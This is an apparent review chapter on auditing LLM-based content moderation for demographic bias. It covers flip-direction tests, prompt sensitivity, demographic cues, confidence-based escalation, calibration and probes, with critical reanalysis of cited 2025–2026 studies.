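### Testing direction

A flip count treats a change from "remove" to "keep" the same as a change from "keep" to "remove". If 20 posts flip and 10 go each way, neither group does worse overall. But if 15 of the 20 are removed only when they name Muslims, Muslims probably do worse.

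The exact McNemar test checks whether labels flip more often in one direction than the other. It excludes posts whose label stays the same and treats each flip as a coin toss, because both directions are equally likely if there is no demographic effect. With 20 flips, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance 4.1 percent of the time, while a 10 to 10 split gives no evidence of a direction. With four flips, the p-value is 12.5 percent even if all of them go in the same direction, so at least six flips are needed to reach the usual 5 percent level.

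The test needs only one run of each version but many independent posts. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a consistent shift of ten percentage points reached significance in 44 percent of trials with 100 cases and 94 percent of trials with 300. In a template audit, 71 endings attached to one hostile phrase don't count as 71 independent posts.

Opposite effects can still cancel each other out, as they do in an average of signed score changes. When half of the 300 simulated cases shifted up by ten points and half shifted down, the test reached significance only 5 percent of the time. An audit should therefore test different kinds of posts separately.

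Even harmless edits can shift a model's judgements more in one direction than the other. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two people, if either, a text supported as the answer to a stereotype-related question. They then added typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation to the same 3,822 texts. At realistic levels, this changed between 0.7 and 12.3 percent of judgements, depending on the model and the type of noise. Changes from "neither" to one of the people were far more common than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120.

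If a swap also makes the spelling less standard, a signed test could find a consistent effect that comes from the spelling rather than the demographic cue. Ryu and colleagues found that ending sentences with particles from Singaporean, Indian or West African English changed Llama's judgements in 12.0 percent of cases, while ending them with internet fillers such as "lol" changed them in 10.6 percent. Much of the apparent reaction to the particles may therefore be a reaction to informal writing.

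### Changing the policy prompt

A platform's instructions are another source of instability. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* using posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave models four versions of Bluesky's policy: short label descriptions alone, descriptions with the reasons behind the rules, descriptions with detailed criteria, and all three together. Across the four versions, Gemma 4's decision on whether to flag a post stayed the same for 95 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and Qwen3.5's stayed the same for 96 percent.

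These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because human annotators judged only 2.7 percent of the posts unsafe, and most of the others were probably easy to leave alone under any version of the policy. The 40 to 50 posts whose status changed outnumber the 27 that the annotators would have flagged. Some changes were also improvements, because the detailed criteria brought the models closer to the human decisions. The 4 to 5 percent therefore reflects sensitivity to the policy's content as well as its wording, so it would overstate the noise floor.

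Specific labels were less stable than the decision whether to flag a post. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most changes were between related labels, including "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". This matters for demographic tests because "intolerant" is the label for discrimination against protected groups, and a post can stay flagged while the model switches between that label and another. Majumdar and colleagues did not test for demographic bias.

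Changes that carry no information about the policy can also affect a model's decision. Ryu and colleagues point out that models acting as judges tend to favour an option because of its position in the list. The order of the answer options therefore has to stay fixed throughout a demographic test.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to avoid sensitivity to the prompt. Its system finds similar past cases and classifies the new post by a vote over their labels, without giving a language model the policy. Changing the group named in a post could still affect which cases the system finds.

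### Testing one post against its own noise floor

The following procedure adapts the paraphrase baseline and the repeated runs to a single post. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bellibatlu and colleagues tested it on moderation.

1. Keep the policy, the prompt, the order of the options, the model version and the sampling settings as the platform uses them.
2. Run the unchanged post several times. If the score is always the same, one run of each later version is enough. If the result varies, run every version equally often, in random order, and use the average score or the share of removals.
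3. Write several paraphrases that keep the group name and change about as many tokens as the swap would. Have a person check that the policy applies to each of them in the same way.
4. Insert every group name into every wording, including the original.
5. Compare the score gap caused by the swap with the gaps caused by rewording.
6. Check whether the same group gets the higher score in every wording.

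Take the earlier example, "The Muslim family downstairs is up to something again", with its removal threshold of 0.70. The scores for the new wordings are invented too:

| Wording | Muslim | Buddhist | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| "household" for "family" | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "below" for "downstairs" | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| "are" for "is" | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
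| "once more" for "again" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| no full stop | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the original wording, replacing Muslims with Buddhists flips the label and lowers the score by 0.08. Using "once more" while still naming Muslims has the same effect. The Buddhist version also scores higher than the Muslim version in two of the six wordings, so the direction isn't consistent. Ordinary instability could therefore explain the flip in the Buddhist version.

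The Christian copy scores 0.16 lower, twice the largest gap from rewording, and it scores lower in all six wordings. If the direction were random, the chance of all six agreeing would be 2/64, or 3.1 percent. Testing two names requires a stricter limit of 2.5 percent for each, so the tester would need a seventh wording. If the Christian copy scored lower there too, the probability would fall to 1.6 percent. The size of the gap is weaker evidence on its own, because even if the swap were just another rewording, it would have a one in six chance of causing the largest of the six gaps.

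The procedure takes too many model calls to run on every post. Twenty alternative names require ten wordings to reach the corrected limit, or 210 calls even if each version needs only one run. The procedure is better suited to appeals, or to a sample of the posts flagged by a check that takes less compute.

Systems that return only a label can require even more runs when that label varies from run to run. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 55 and 45 percent requires roughly 400 runs of each version. For rates of 90 and 50 percent, about 20 runs of each are enough.

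A consistent gap may also come from the model's reaction to the word that names a group rather than to the group itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues included an invented nationality among their controls to measure how a model reacts to an unfamiliar word. A moderation test could do the same. It could also try a second term for the group, although different cues for one group can have different effects.

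Paraphrasing a post without changing its meaning is harder in moderation than in most tasks, because small changes in wording can make the post more hostile. For example, "those people" may sound more contemptuous than "these people". A paraphrase that changes the meaning raises the noise floor and can hide a real demographic effect. The result may also depend on the kind of paraphrase. In *Not Self-Decidable*, GPT-4o was nearly stable on items reworded by another model, but it was the least stable model on items placed in neutral template sentences.

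A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily unfair, since the policy may protect one group and not the other. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *BELIEFSIM*, where they used models to predict which people would believe a false claim. For one test, they used only claims that people from different groups had judged alike, so a change in the prediction couldn't reflect a real difference between the groups. A moderation team could likewise start with posts that reviewers would label the same way whichever group the posts named.

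A null result doesn't show that the decision is sound. A demographic effect may exist but be too small to detect with the available wordings, and whoever wrote the version with "Muslim" still loses a post that would have stayed up with "Buddhist". The post would also have stayed up with "once more" instead of "again", and that instability is reason enough to escalate the decision.

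## Different cues for the same group

A swap whose effect exceeds the noise still tests only one way of signalling a group. A model can infer that an author is Black from a first name, a dialect, a profile line or earlier messages. Auditors usually test one of these cues and treat the result as the effect of race. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models and found that the choice of cue can reverse the conclusion. The prompts asked for advice, so the study is only indirect evidence about moderation.

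### One question, five versions

The team started from 501 questions about healthcare, salaries and legal problems, which came from Kearney, Binns and Gal's *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). Varying the questions, job profiles and cities produced 14,440 base prompts. One of them describes a symptom, asks "Should I go to the doctor?" and tells the model to answer only yes or no. Here is how each cue changes it:

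| Cue | What changes |
|---|---|
| None | "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days." |
| First name | a memory note comes first: "User name is Tyrone" |
| Explicit label | a memory note comes first: "User is a Black male" |
| Dialogue history | a Black man's earlier conversation about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power comes first |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." |

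The names came from three academic lists, and the conversations came from two datasets whose users had stated their race and gender. GPT-5 nano translated the prompts into African American English, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. The dialect prompts have no White counterpart, so the team compared them with the unmarked originals.

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

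### Comparing shifts from a baseline

For each base prompt $i$ and cue $c$, the team calculated how far the average answer moved from the answer without a cue:

$$\delta_i^c=\bar y_i^{\,c}-\bar y_i^{\,0},$$

where $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or a salary in dollars. They then correlated the shifts for two cues across all base prompts. A correlation near 1 means that both cues push the same prompts in the same direction, and a correlation near 0 means that the effect of one cue doesn't help to predict the effect of the other.

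| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, two dialogue datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialogue history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White names, or Black and White dialogue histories | 0.99 |
| Black and White explicit labels | 0.89 |

On average, answers to the Black and White versions of the same cue correlate at about 0.98, while answers to different cues for the same race correlate at about 0.66. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the form of the cue affects the answers more than the group it signals.

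The conclusion is probably right, but the shared baseline inflates these correlations. The models sampled their answers, and every shift subtracts the same no-cue answer. A chance "yes" in the baseline therefore lowers the shifts for all cues at once and makes them look alike. If no cue had any effect, and all the variation came from sampling, the expected correlation would be

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/k_A)(1+1/k_B)}},$$

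where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of versions of each base prompt under the two cues. Each name list supplied 100 Black and 100 White names, which gives 0.99. The explicit labels came in 11 Black and 8 White versions, which gives 0.90. Both values are almost exactly what the study found between races, so the high correlations aren't good evidence that the models treated Black and White users alike.

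The evidence for differences between cues is stronger. Names and dialogue histories would also correlate at 0.99 if neither had an effect, far above the average correlation of 0.70 between dialogue histories and other cues. Dialect's shifts are noisier because it has only one version per base prompt, but with sampling noise alone, its correlation with names would still be about 0.70. The reported 0.49 therefore points to a real difference, though a smaller one than the table suggests. Names and explicit labels may look similar partly because both are presented in a memory note.

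GPT-5.2's average answers support the same conclusion without relying on the correlations. The team ran 150 prompts per task five times under each of eight conditions, including one with no cue. Depending on the condition, the share of healthcare questions answered "yes" ranged from 72 to 92 percent, and the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. These ranges were 5 to 18 times larger than the variation between runs. The gaps between Black and White users were much smaller.

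### When the racial gap changes direction

To measure those gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. A ratio of 1.02 means Black users got "yes" 2 percent more often, or a 2 percent higher salary. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.993–1.077 | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 |
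| Legal | 0.959–1.024 | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999–1.018 | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 |

In legal advice, one cue made GPT-5.2 about 4 percent less likely to answer "yes" to Black users, and another made it about 2 percent more likely. The team counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95 percent confidence intervals didn't overlap. Of the nine combinations of task and model, eight had reversals for race and eight had them for gender.

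Most of these gaps are small, and an audit this large can detect very small ones. The confidence intervals would also be too narrow if the team treated all prompts as independent, since the 5,000 legal prompts reuse 197 scenarios.

The team also compared each cue's result (favours Black users, favours White users or no gap) with the most common result for that task and model. For race, 32.4 percent of the results differed from the most common one. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as how often an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong, but the figure also includes cases where one cue showed a gap and the others showed none. The most common result is also not necessarily correct. Name lists and dialogue datasets supplied five of the eight results, which may help explain why dialect differed most often, in six of nine combinations.

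### Why the cues differ

One possible reason is that some cues signal race more strongly than others. To check this, the team gave the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or unknown. These are the percentages of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as Black:

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.1 |
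| Dialect | 9.7 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| First name | 8.6–35.6 | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dialogue history | 0.2 | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 |

If a name test finds no racial gap, then, the reason may only be that the model didn't connect the names with a race. But signal strength can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 never classified a dialect prompt as coming from a Black user, yet it recommended salaries about 8 percent lower for those prompts.

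Cues also change other features of the prompt, such as its reading level. Dialogue histories raised it by about five school grades, and dialect lowered it by two thirds of a grade. Tonneau and colleagues used regressions to predict the answers from the reading level, the race the cue signalled and the race the model inferred. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race in seven. When they added five more features, including length, sentiment and politeness, inferred race was significant in only four. For Llama's legal advice, each extra grade was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of a "yes", so a dialogue history could lower the chance by about 11 points through reading level alone. This is only a correlation, because the team didn't vary reading level separately.

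The topics a user discussed earlier can also be associated with differences in a model's advice. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed real conversations before similar advice questions. Salary recommendations tended to be higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about budgets or job searches. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which can produce an age gap even if the model never infers anyone's age. Topic was the strongest predictor they found, but it left much of the variation unexplained. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users from the same demographic group differed by an average of $1,678 when the users had discussed different topics and $1,494 when they had discussed the same one.

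### How much the choice of cue matters elsewhere

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the answers given under different cues. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tonneau and colleagues, because the correlations are between the answers themselves, not their shifts from a baseline. A question that nearly always gets a "yes" will get one under any cue, which raises the correlation even if the cues have different effects.

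They tested for group differences in 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute, and the results varied greatly with the cue. Names in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) produced significant differences in one combination, explicit labels in the user's message in 20, and real conversation histories in nine. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) likewise found less decision bias in most models when names replaced explicit labels.

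An explicit label can also have a larger effect than dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) asked Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. The model failed 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was White. When the instruction was in African American English and didn't state the user's race, the gap was only 0.6 points. But nearly all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and the dialect version also left out the user's occupation. The difference may reflect the format of the prompt as well as the racial cue.

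### Two cues in a moderation test

If moderation models behave similarly, a post that keeps its label when "Muslim" is changed to "Christian" may still get a different one when its author's name or dialect changes. For example, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the steadiest model in Wang and Song's group-name audit, but we can infer little from that about how it handles dialect.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, did test two cues for the same speakers in moderation. They took 3,000 posts and signalled five ethnicities, either by adding a phrase such as "The Indian person said" or by rewriting the post in a dialect. Four models then classified each version as hateful or not hateful. The table gives the range of flip rates across the five ethnicities, in percent:

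| Model | Stated ethnicity | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3 | 7.7–10.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7 | 8.9–12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3 | 20.0–23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0 | 12.1–15.3 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, 8.5 percent of posts flipped in African American English and 2.3 percent flipped when the phrase identified the speaker as African American. The paper doesn't report how many posts flipped under both cues, but even if every post in the smaller group also flipped in dialect, a test using only the stated ethnicity would still miss about 73 percent of the dialect flips. Dialect doesn't always cause more flips, since with Llama 3 8B the rate was 14.4 percent for dialect and 24.0 percent for stated ethnicity.

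The dialect figures probably overstate the effect of dialect itself. Llama 3 8B wrote the dialect versions and sometimes changed what a post said. It turned a post about wanting to shoot children into a British one recommending "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the label changed from hateful to not hateful. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, it returned a refusal, which could account for up to 2.5 percentage points of the average flip rate. British English also caused more flips than African American English in three of the four models. This suggests much of the effect came from rewriting the whole post. A paraphrase baseline would have helped to measure how much.

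Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that occur in real use and reporting each result separately, along with the range, instead of one pooled figure. For a moderation team, the most relevant cues are the ones its model receives, and dialect is always among them because it is part of the post itself.

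## Model confidence and topic associations as warning signs

Testing a post with twenty group names, two author names and one dialect rewrite takes 23 extra model calls, not counting paraphrases to measure the noise floor. A warning sign based on the original post alone would take much less compute. One candidate is low confidence in the decision, and another is a topic that the model tends to associate with toxicity.

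### Whose labels a model follows

*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses model confidence to study how closely 11 models follow the judgements of white male, white female, non-white male and non-white female annotators, the people who label messages as hateful or not. Eight of the models are hate speech classifiers and three are general-purpose language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The messages come from two datasets, SBIC (44,671 messages with about three labels each) and CREHate (1,580 messages with about 27 labels each).

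The method starts with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from a label:

$$b(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{Y}}(o_j-p_j)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible labels, $p_j$ is the model's probability for label $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the chosen label $y$ and 0 otherwise. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9, its Brier score is 0.01 against the label "hateful" and 0.81 against "not hateful".

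The conformity delta is the score against one annotator's label minus the score against the majority's label. With two labels, it is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the majority. Otherwise it equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the majority's label. In the example, an annotator who chose "not hateful" against the majority gets a delta of 0.80. The delta is positive when the model gives the majority's label a higher probability than the dissenter's, and negative when it gives it a lower one.

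To compare groups, Urbinati and colleagues counted how many deltas were negative, zero or positive, and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shares for all annotators and the shares for each group. They call the result uncertainty divergence, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence because it uses only the signs of the deltas. A model that gives the majority's label a probability of 0.51 gets the same result as one that gives it 0.99. The result depends only on how often a group's members disagree with the majority and which of the two labels the model favors.

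On SBIC, non-white men or non-white women always had the highest divergence. On CREHate, non-white men had the lowest divergence for 10 of the 11 models. The remaining model's row of results may be a copying error, because it is identical to another model's row for SBIC. The paper's conclusion that the models have a hidden bias against non-white people therefore has much better support in SBIC than in CREHate.

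The divergences are also small, at most about 0.01 and usually well below that. A divergence of 0.01 could arise, for example, if 5 percent of all labels went against the majority but nearly 9 percent of one group's labels did.

A platform could use this method to choose between models, but not to flag a new post, because the calculation requires labels from annotators whose demographics are known.

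### Topics behind false alarms

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for topics that models associate with toxicity when they wrongly flag harmless comments. Offensive words explain only some of these mistakes. Among harmless comments from news sites, GPT-4o flagged 49 percent of those with offensive words as toxic and 5.6 percent of those without. But comments without offensive words were so much more common that they made up 70 percent of the false alarms.

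The team collected short comments without offensive words that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B had wrongly flagged. They then asked the same model who had probably written each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated argument on an online forum. The team measured how close the comment and the imagined scenario were to each topic using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so their meanings can be compared.

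The topic amplification index is the share of cases where the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is, minus the share where it is further away. If scenarios move towards politics in 80 percent of cases and away from it in 20 percent, the index is 0.60. The team calculated the same index for comments the model had correctly passed and subtracted it from the index for false alarms. A positive difference means the association is stronger when the model wrongly flags a comment.

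The researchers tested whether false alarms were linked to 17 topics that came up in the scenarios and eight chosen beforehand. Six of those eight are demographic in the usual sense (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian people, men, and women), and the other two are Democrats and Republicans. The strongest links were for topics such as politics, debate and conspiracy, while those for race and gender were weak.

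An imagined scenario doesn't reveal how the model reached its decision, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested whether a topic can change decisions, by adding a prefix to 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral prefix was "In a discussion about something, someone commented". The table shows the percentage of comments each model wrongly flagged:

| Speaker and topic in the prefix | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
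|---|---|---|---|
| someone, something | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| a colleague, workplace | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| a politician, politics | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| a Democrat, politics | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| a Republican, politics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

The Democrat and Republican prefixes differ by one word, so they are swapped copies with a cue about the author. Changing "Democrat" to "Republican" raised the false alarm rate by 0.16 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.88 for Llama. These are net changes, so they may undercount the labels that flipped. The team used only one wording for each prefix, so there is no paraphrase baseline, and they didn't test prefixes about race or gender.

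The results could help a platform decide which kinds of posts to audit first. They are a poor basis for flagging individual posts, because even with the Republican prefix, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 98 percent of the harmless comments. Flagging every political post would mostly pick out decisions that the topic hadn't changed.

### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a moderation model is wrong. The moderation model answers with one of four digits, meaning no violation, violation, not enough evidence, or a policy that doesn't settle the case. The second model then combines several signals:

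- the probability of the most likely answer, its lead over the runner-up, and how widely the probability is spread over the top five tokens
- the confidence the moderation model reports when asked, from 0 to 100
- whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers.

The second model is a ridge regression, a simple linear method, trained on posts with known correct labels. It estimates the chance that the moderation decision is right, and the system sends the post to a human reviewer if that chance is too low. The platform can also use the two inconclusive answers to decide where to send a case. If evidence is missing, the case should go to an experienced reviewer, but if the policy has a gap, the rules need to change.

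The team tested the system on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The paper doesn't report precision and recall for finding errors, but its F1 scores and escalation counts imply them. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on about 900 test cases, 150 of which the model got wrong:

| | Lead over the runner-up alone | Learned flag |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.836 | 0.935 |
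| Cases escalated | 331 | 148 |
| Errors among them | 117 | 105 |
| Precision | 35% | 71% |
| Recall | 78% | 70% |

The learned flag missed 12 more errors but needed fewer than half as many reviews. The paper's headline F1 score of 94 percent is less informative, because it measures how well the system identifies correct decisions, which are much more common.

The reported savings are too high. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a human review at about 64 percent of the cost of a missed error, and calculate the total as

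$$C=c_{\text{miss}}M+(c_{\text{review}}-c_{\text{miss}})K+c_{\text{review}}U,$$

where $M$ is the number of missed errors, $K$ the number caught, and $U$ the number of correct decisions sent for review. A caught error already lowers the total by no longer counting in $M$. Subtracting $c_{\text{miss}}$ again counts the benefit twice, so a perfect flag would have a negative cost.

The paper reports a cost of $38 with the learned flag and $127 with no review, a saving of 70 percent. If each benefit is counted only once, the saving is about 7 percent, because the 45 missed errors and 148 reviews cost as much as $45+0.64\times148\approx140$ missed errors, compared with 150 without review. Human review saves money only if the flag's precision is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. The learned flag's precision of 71 percent is just above the required 64 percent,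 while the simpler flag's 35 percent is far below it. The team also removed some correct decisions to balance the data, so precision on ordinary traffic could be lower.

The learned flag had a higher AUROC than any single confidence signal for all seven models tested on text. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, it did so for only three of nine models, so a platform would have to test the flag on its own content.

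A second model can also flag likely errors without access to the moderation model's probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and had it judge whether another system's decision was correct. On datasets not included in those examples, it found errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with an average precision of 70 percent and recall of 67 percent. For another moderation model, Qwen3Guard, the figures were 54 and 57 percent. Most of the 13 datasets concern attacks on AI systems, and the paper doesn't report results by demographic group.

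### Calibration does not find errors

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is correct in 80 percent of the cases where its confidence is 80 percent. In the Safety-Flag benchmark, Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds $z$ of a flag by a constant $T$ before converting them back into a probability:

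$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

This $T$ is separate from the sampling temperature. The best $T$ ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. With $T=9$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Across the six models, scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Scaling doesn't change the predicted labels or the ranking of posts by confidence, so a platform that reviews the least confident tenth of its decisions will review the same posts before and after scaling.

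However, temperature scaling can make demographic sensitivity look smaller. At $T=9$, scores of 0.99 and 0.80 for two swapped copies become 0.62 and 0.54, so the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09 even though the model ranks the two groups in the same order. Comparing score gaps between models is therefore misleading if their calibration differs.

How well escalation works depends on whether the model's errors have lower confidence than its correct decisions. Sending reviewers the half of the posts with the lowest model confidence cut Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest from 17.3 to 8.4 percent. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, even though it was better calibrated than Gemma before scaling.

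Some of the errors directly concern identity. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both flagged a harmless post about how hard and freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. Safety-Flag doesn't break down its results by group or dialect, so it can't show whether model confidence is an equally useful warning sign of such mistakes for everyone.

### Groups that gain less from review

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, did break the results down by group, using DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on comments from news sites. The system decides the most confident cases itself and defers the rest to reviewers. The last four columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments mentioning each group than for comments mentioning no group:

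| Decided automatically | Error rate, all comments | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Deferring 30 percent of comments removed most errors overall and nearly closed the gaps for women and men, but errors on comments mentioning white people remained common. Surana attributes this to harmless comments that the classifier labeled toxic with high confidence, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91.

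That explanation probably covers only a few of the remaining errors. Just 0.5 percent of harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 0.9, and once a well-calibrated classifier has deferred its least confident 30 percent of decisions, few of the rest will be below 90 percent confidence. Most of the remaining errors are probably toxic comments that the classifier confidently passed. Some could also be labeling mistakes, because the dataset counts a comment containing "Nazi scum" as harmless. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because the test set has only 276 comments mentioning white people.

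*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds defer decisions most often for the smallest subgroups. On a platform that holds deferred posts for review, those groups' posts would take longer to appear. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that deferring low-confidence decisions can widen the differences between groups. A platform should therefore compare how often each group's posts are deferred and how often the remaining decisions are wrong.

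### When a model is confident and biased

Low-confidence flags are designed to find likely errors, but a model can make a demographically sensitive decision with high confidence. In the FairToT data, GPT-3.5-Turbo was 95 percent confident that "come together white people or perish" wasn't hateful. A low-confidence flag would miss this post, even though the hate score was far higher with any of the three other group names.

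The share of flipped decisions that such a flag can catch depends on the size of the demographic effect. If a swap changes the log-odds of removal by 0.5, about the size of the gender effect in the biography test, and the platform removes posts scoring above 0.50, the swap can flip only decisions with scores between 0.38 and 0.62. Flagging everything in that range would catch every flip, but roughly half the flagged posts would keep their label after the swap if the effect always went in the same direction. For the post about white people, the smallest of the three changes in log-odds was 4.8. Catching every flip from a change that large would require flagging all scores between about 0.01 and 0.99.

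Predicting errors perfectly would not reliably detect demographic sensitivity either. In *BiasHeal*'s results on film reviews, the sentiment model was wrong on about 49 of the 145 predictions that the alarm had marked as sensitive to gender, and on about 447 of the other 6,387. Flagging every error and nothing else would therefore have detected gender sensitivity with a precision of about 10 percent (49 of 496) and a recall of about 34 percent (49 of 145). The overlap between errors and sensitivity may be larger or smaller in moderation.

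A limited search found no study that measures how well any of these flags identifies messages known to be demographically sensitive, so there are no direct precision or recall figures. The same is true of FairToT's variance flag and of using disagreement between assigned personas as a flag.

### Probing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It can detect which group a text refers to without any swapped copies, but only on a model whose internals the platform can access. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six older language models. When every text contained a demographic cue, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30 percent of the texts contained one, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

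That drop is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Given a random text from each class, a probe that recognises every cue ranks the pair correctly if at least one of the texts contains a cue, and otherwise has to guess. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts contain cues, the highest possible AUROC is therefore about

$$1-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.755 for $\alpha=0.3$. A low AUROC can thus mean that few texts mention a group, not that the model has no information about groups. With too few texts, a probe may also fail to detect information that is there.

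Even a perfect probe would show only that a text mentions a group, not that the mention changes the model's decision. Every sentence in Wang and Song's audit names a group, so a flag based on such a probe would mark all 325 hateful templates. Its recall would be 100 percent, but its precision would equal the flip rate, which was at most 10.5 percent for the models tested.

A model can also represent a person's identity internally but make little use of it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the whole demographic description in a prompt barely changed a model's predictions of survey answers. On one question, two age groups' actual answers differed by 11 points, but changing the age group moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

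A probe for sensitivity would need different training data, with each message labelled by whether swapping the demographic group changes the moderation decision. FairSteer's bias detector comes closer to this than a probe for group names does, but its developers didn't test it on moderation.

### One true alarm in five

Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 posts are demographically sensitive, and a flag catches 80 percent of them but also marks 10 percent of the other posts. These rates are invented, and the 80 percent recall is well above what *BiasHeal* would suggest for an error flag.

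| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The flag is right for 240 of the 1,210 posts it marks, a precision of 20 percent. To reach 50 percent precision at the same recall, it would have to mark no more than 2.5 percent of the posts that aren't sensitive.

Sending all 1,210 posts to human reviewers would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than a fifth as much as a missed sensitive decision. A better use of the flag would be to choose which posts to test with swapped copies. With twenty alternative group names, that takes 24,200 extra calls, compared with 200,000 for testing every post. The platform would still miss 60 sensitive posts, or about 200 if the flag's recall were only 34 percent.

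To measure a flag's recall, a platform has to test posts that the flag didn't mark. It could run swapped copies and paraphrases of every post in a random sample of its traffic, then check which of the sensitive posts the flag had caught. A sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about 30 sensitive ones, so a recall of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Testing all 10,000 posts would reduce the margin to under 5 points. That would take 200,000 calls for the swapped copies and more for the paraphrases, but the platform would need to repeat the test only when the model, the policy or the mix of posts changed.

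## Reclaimed slurs and other cues about the author

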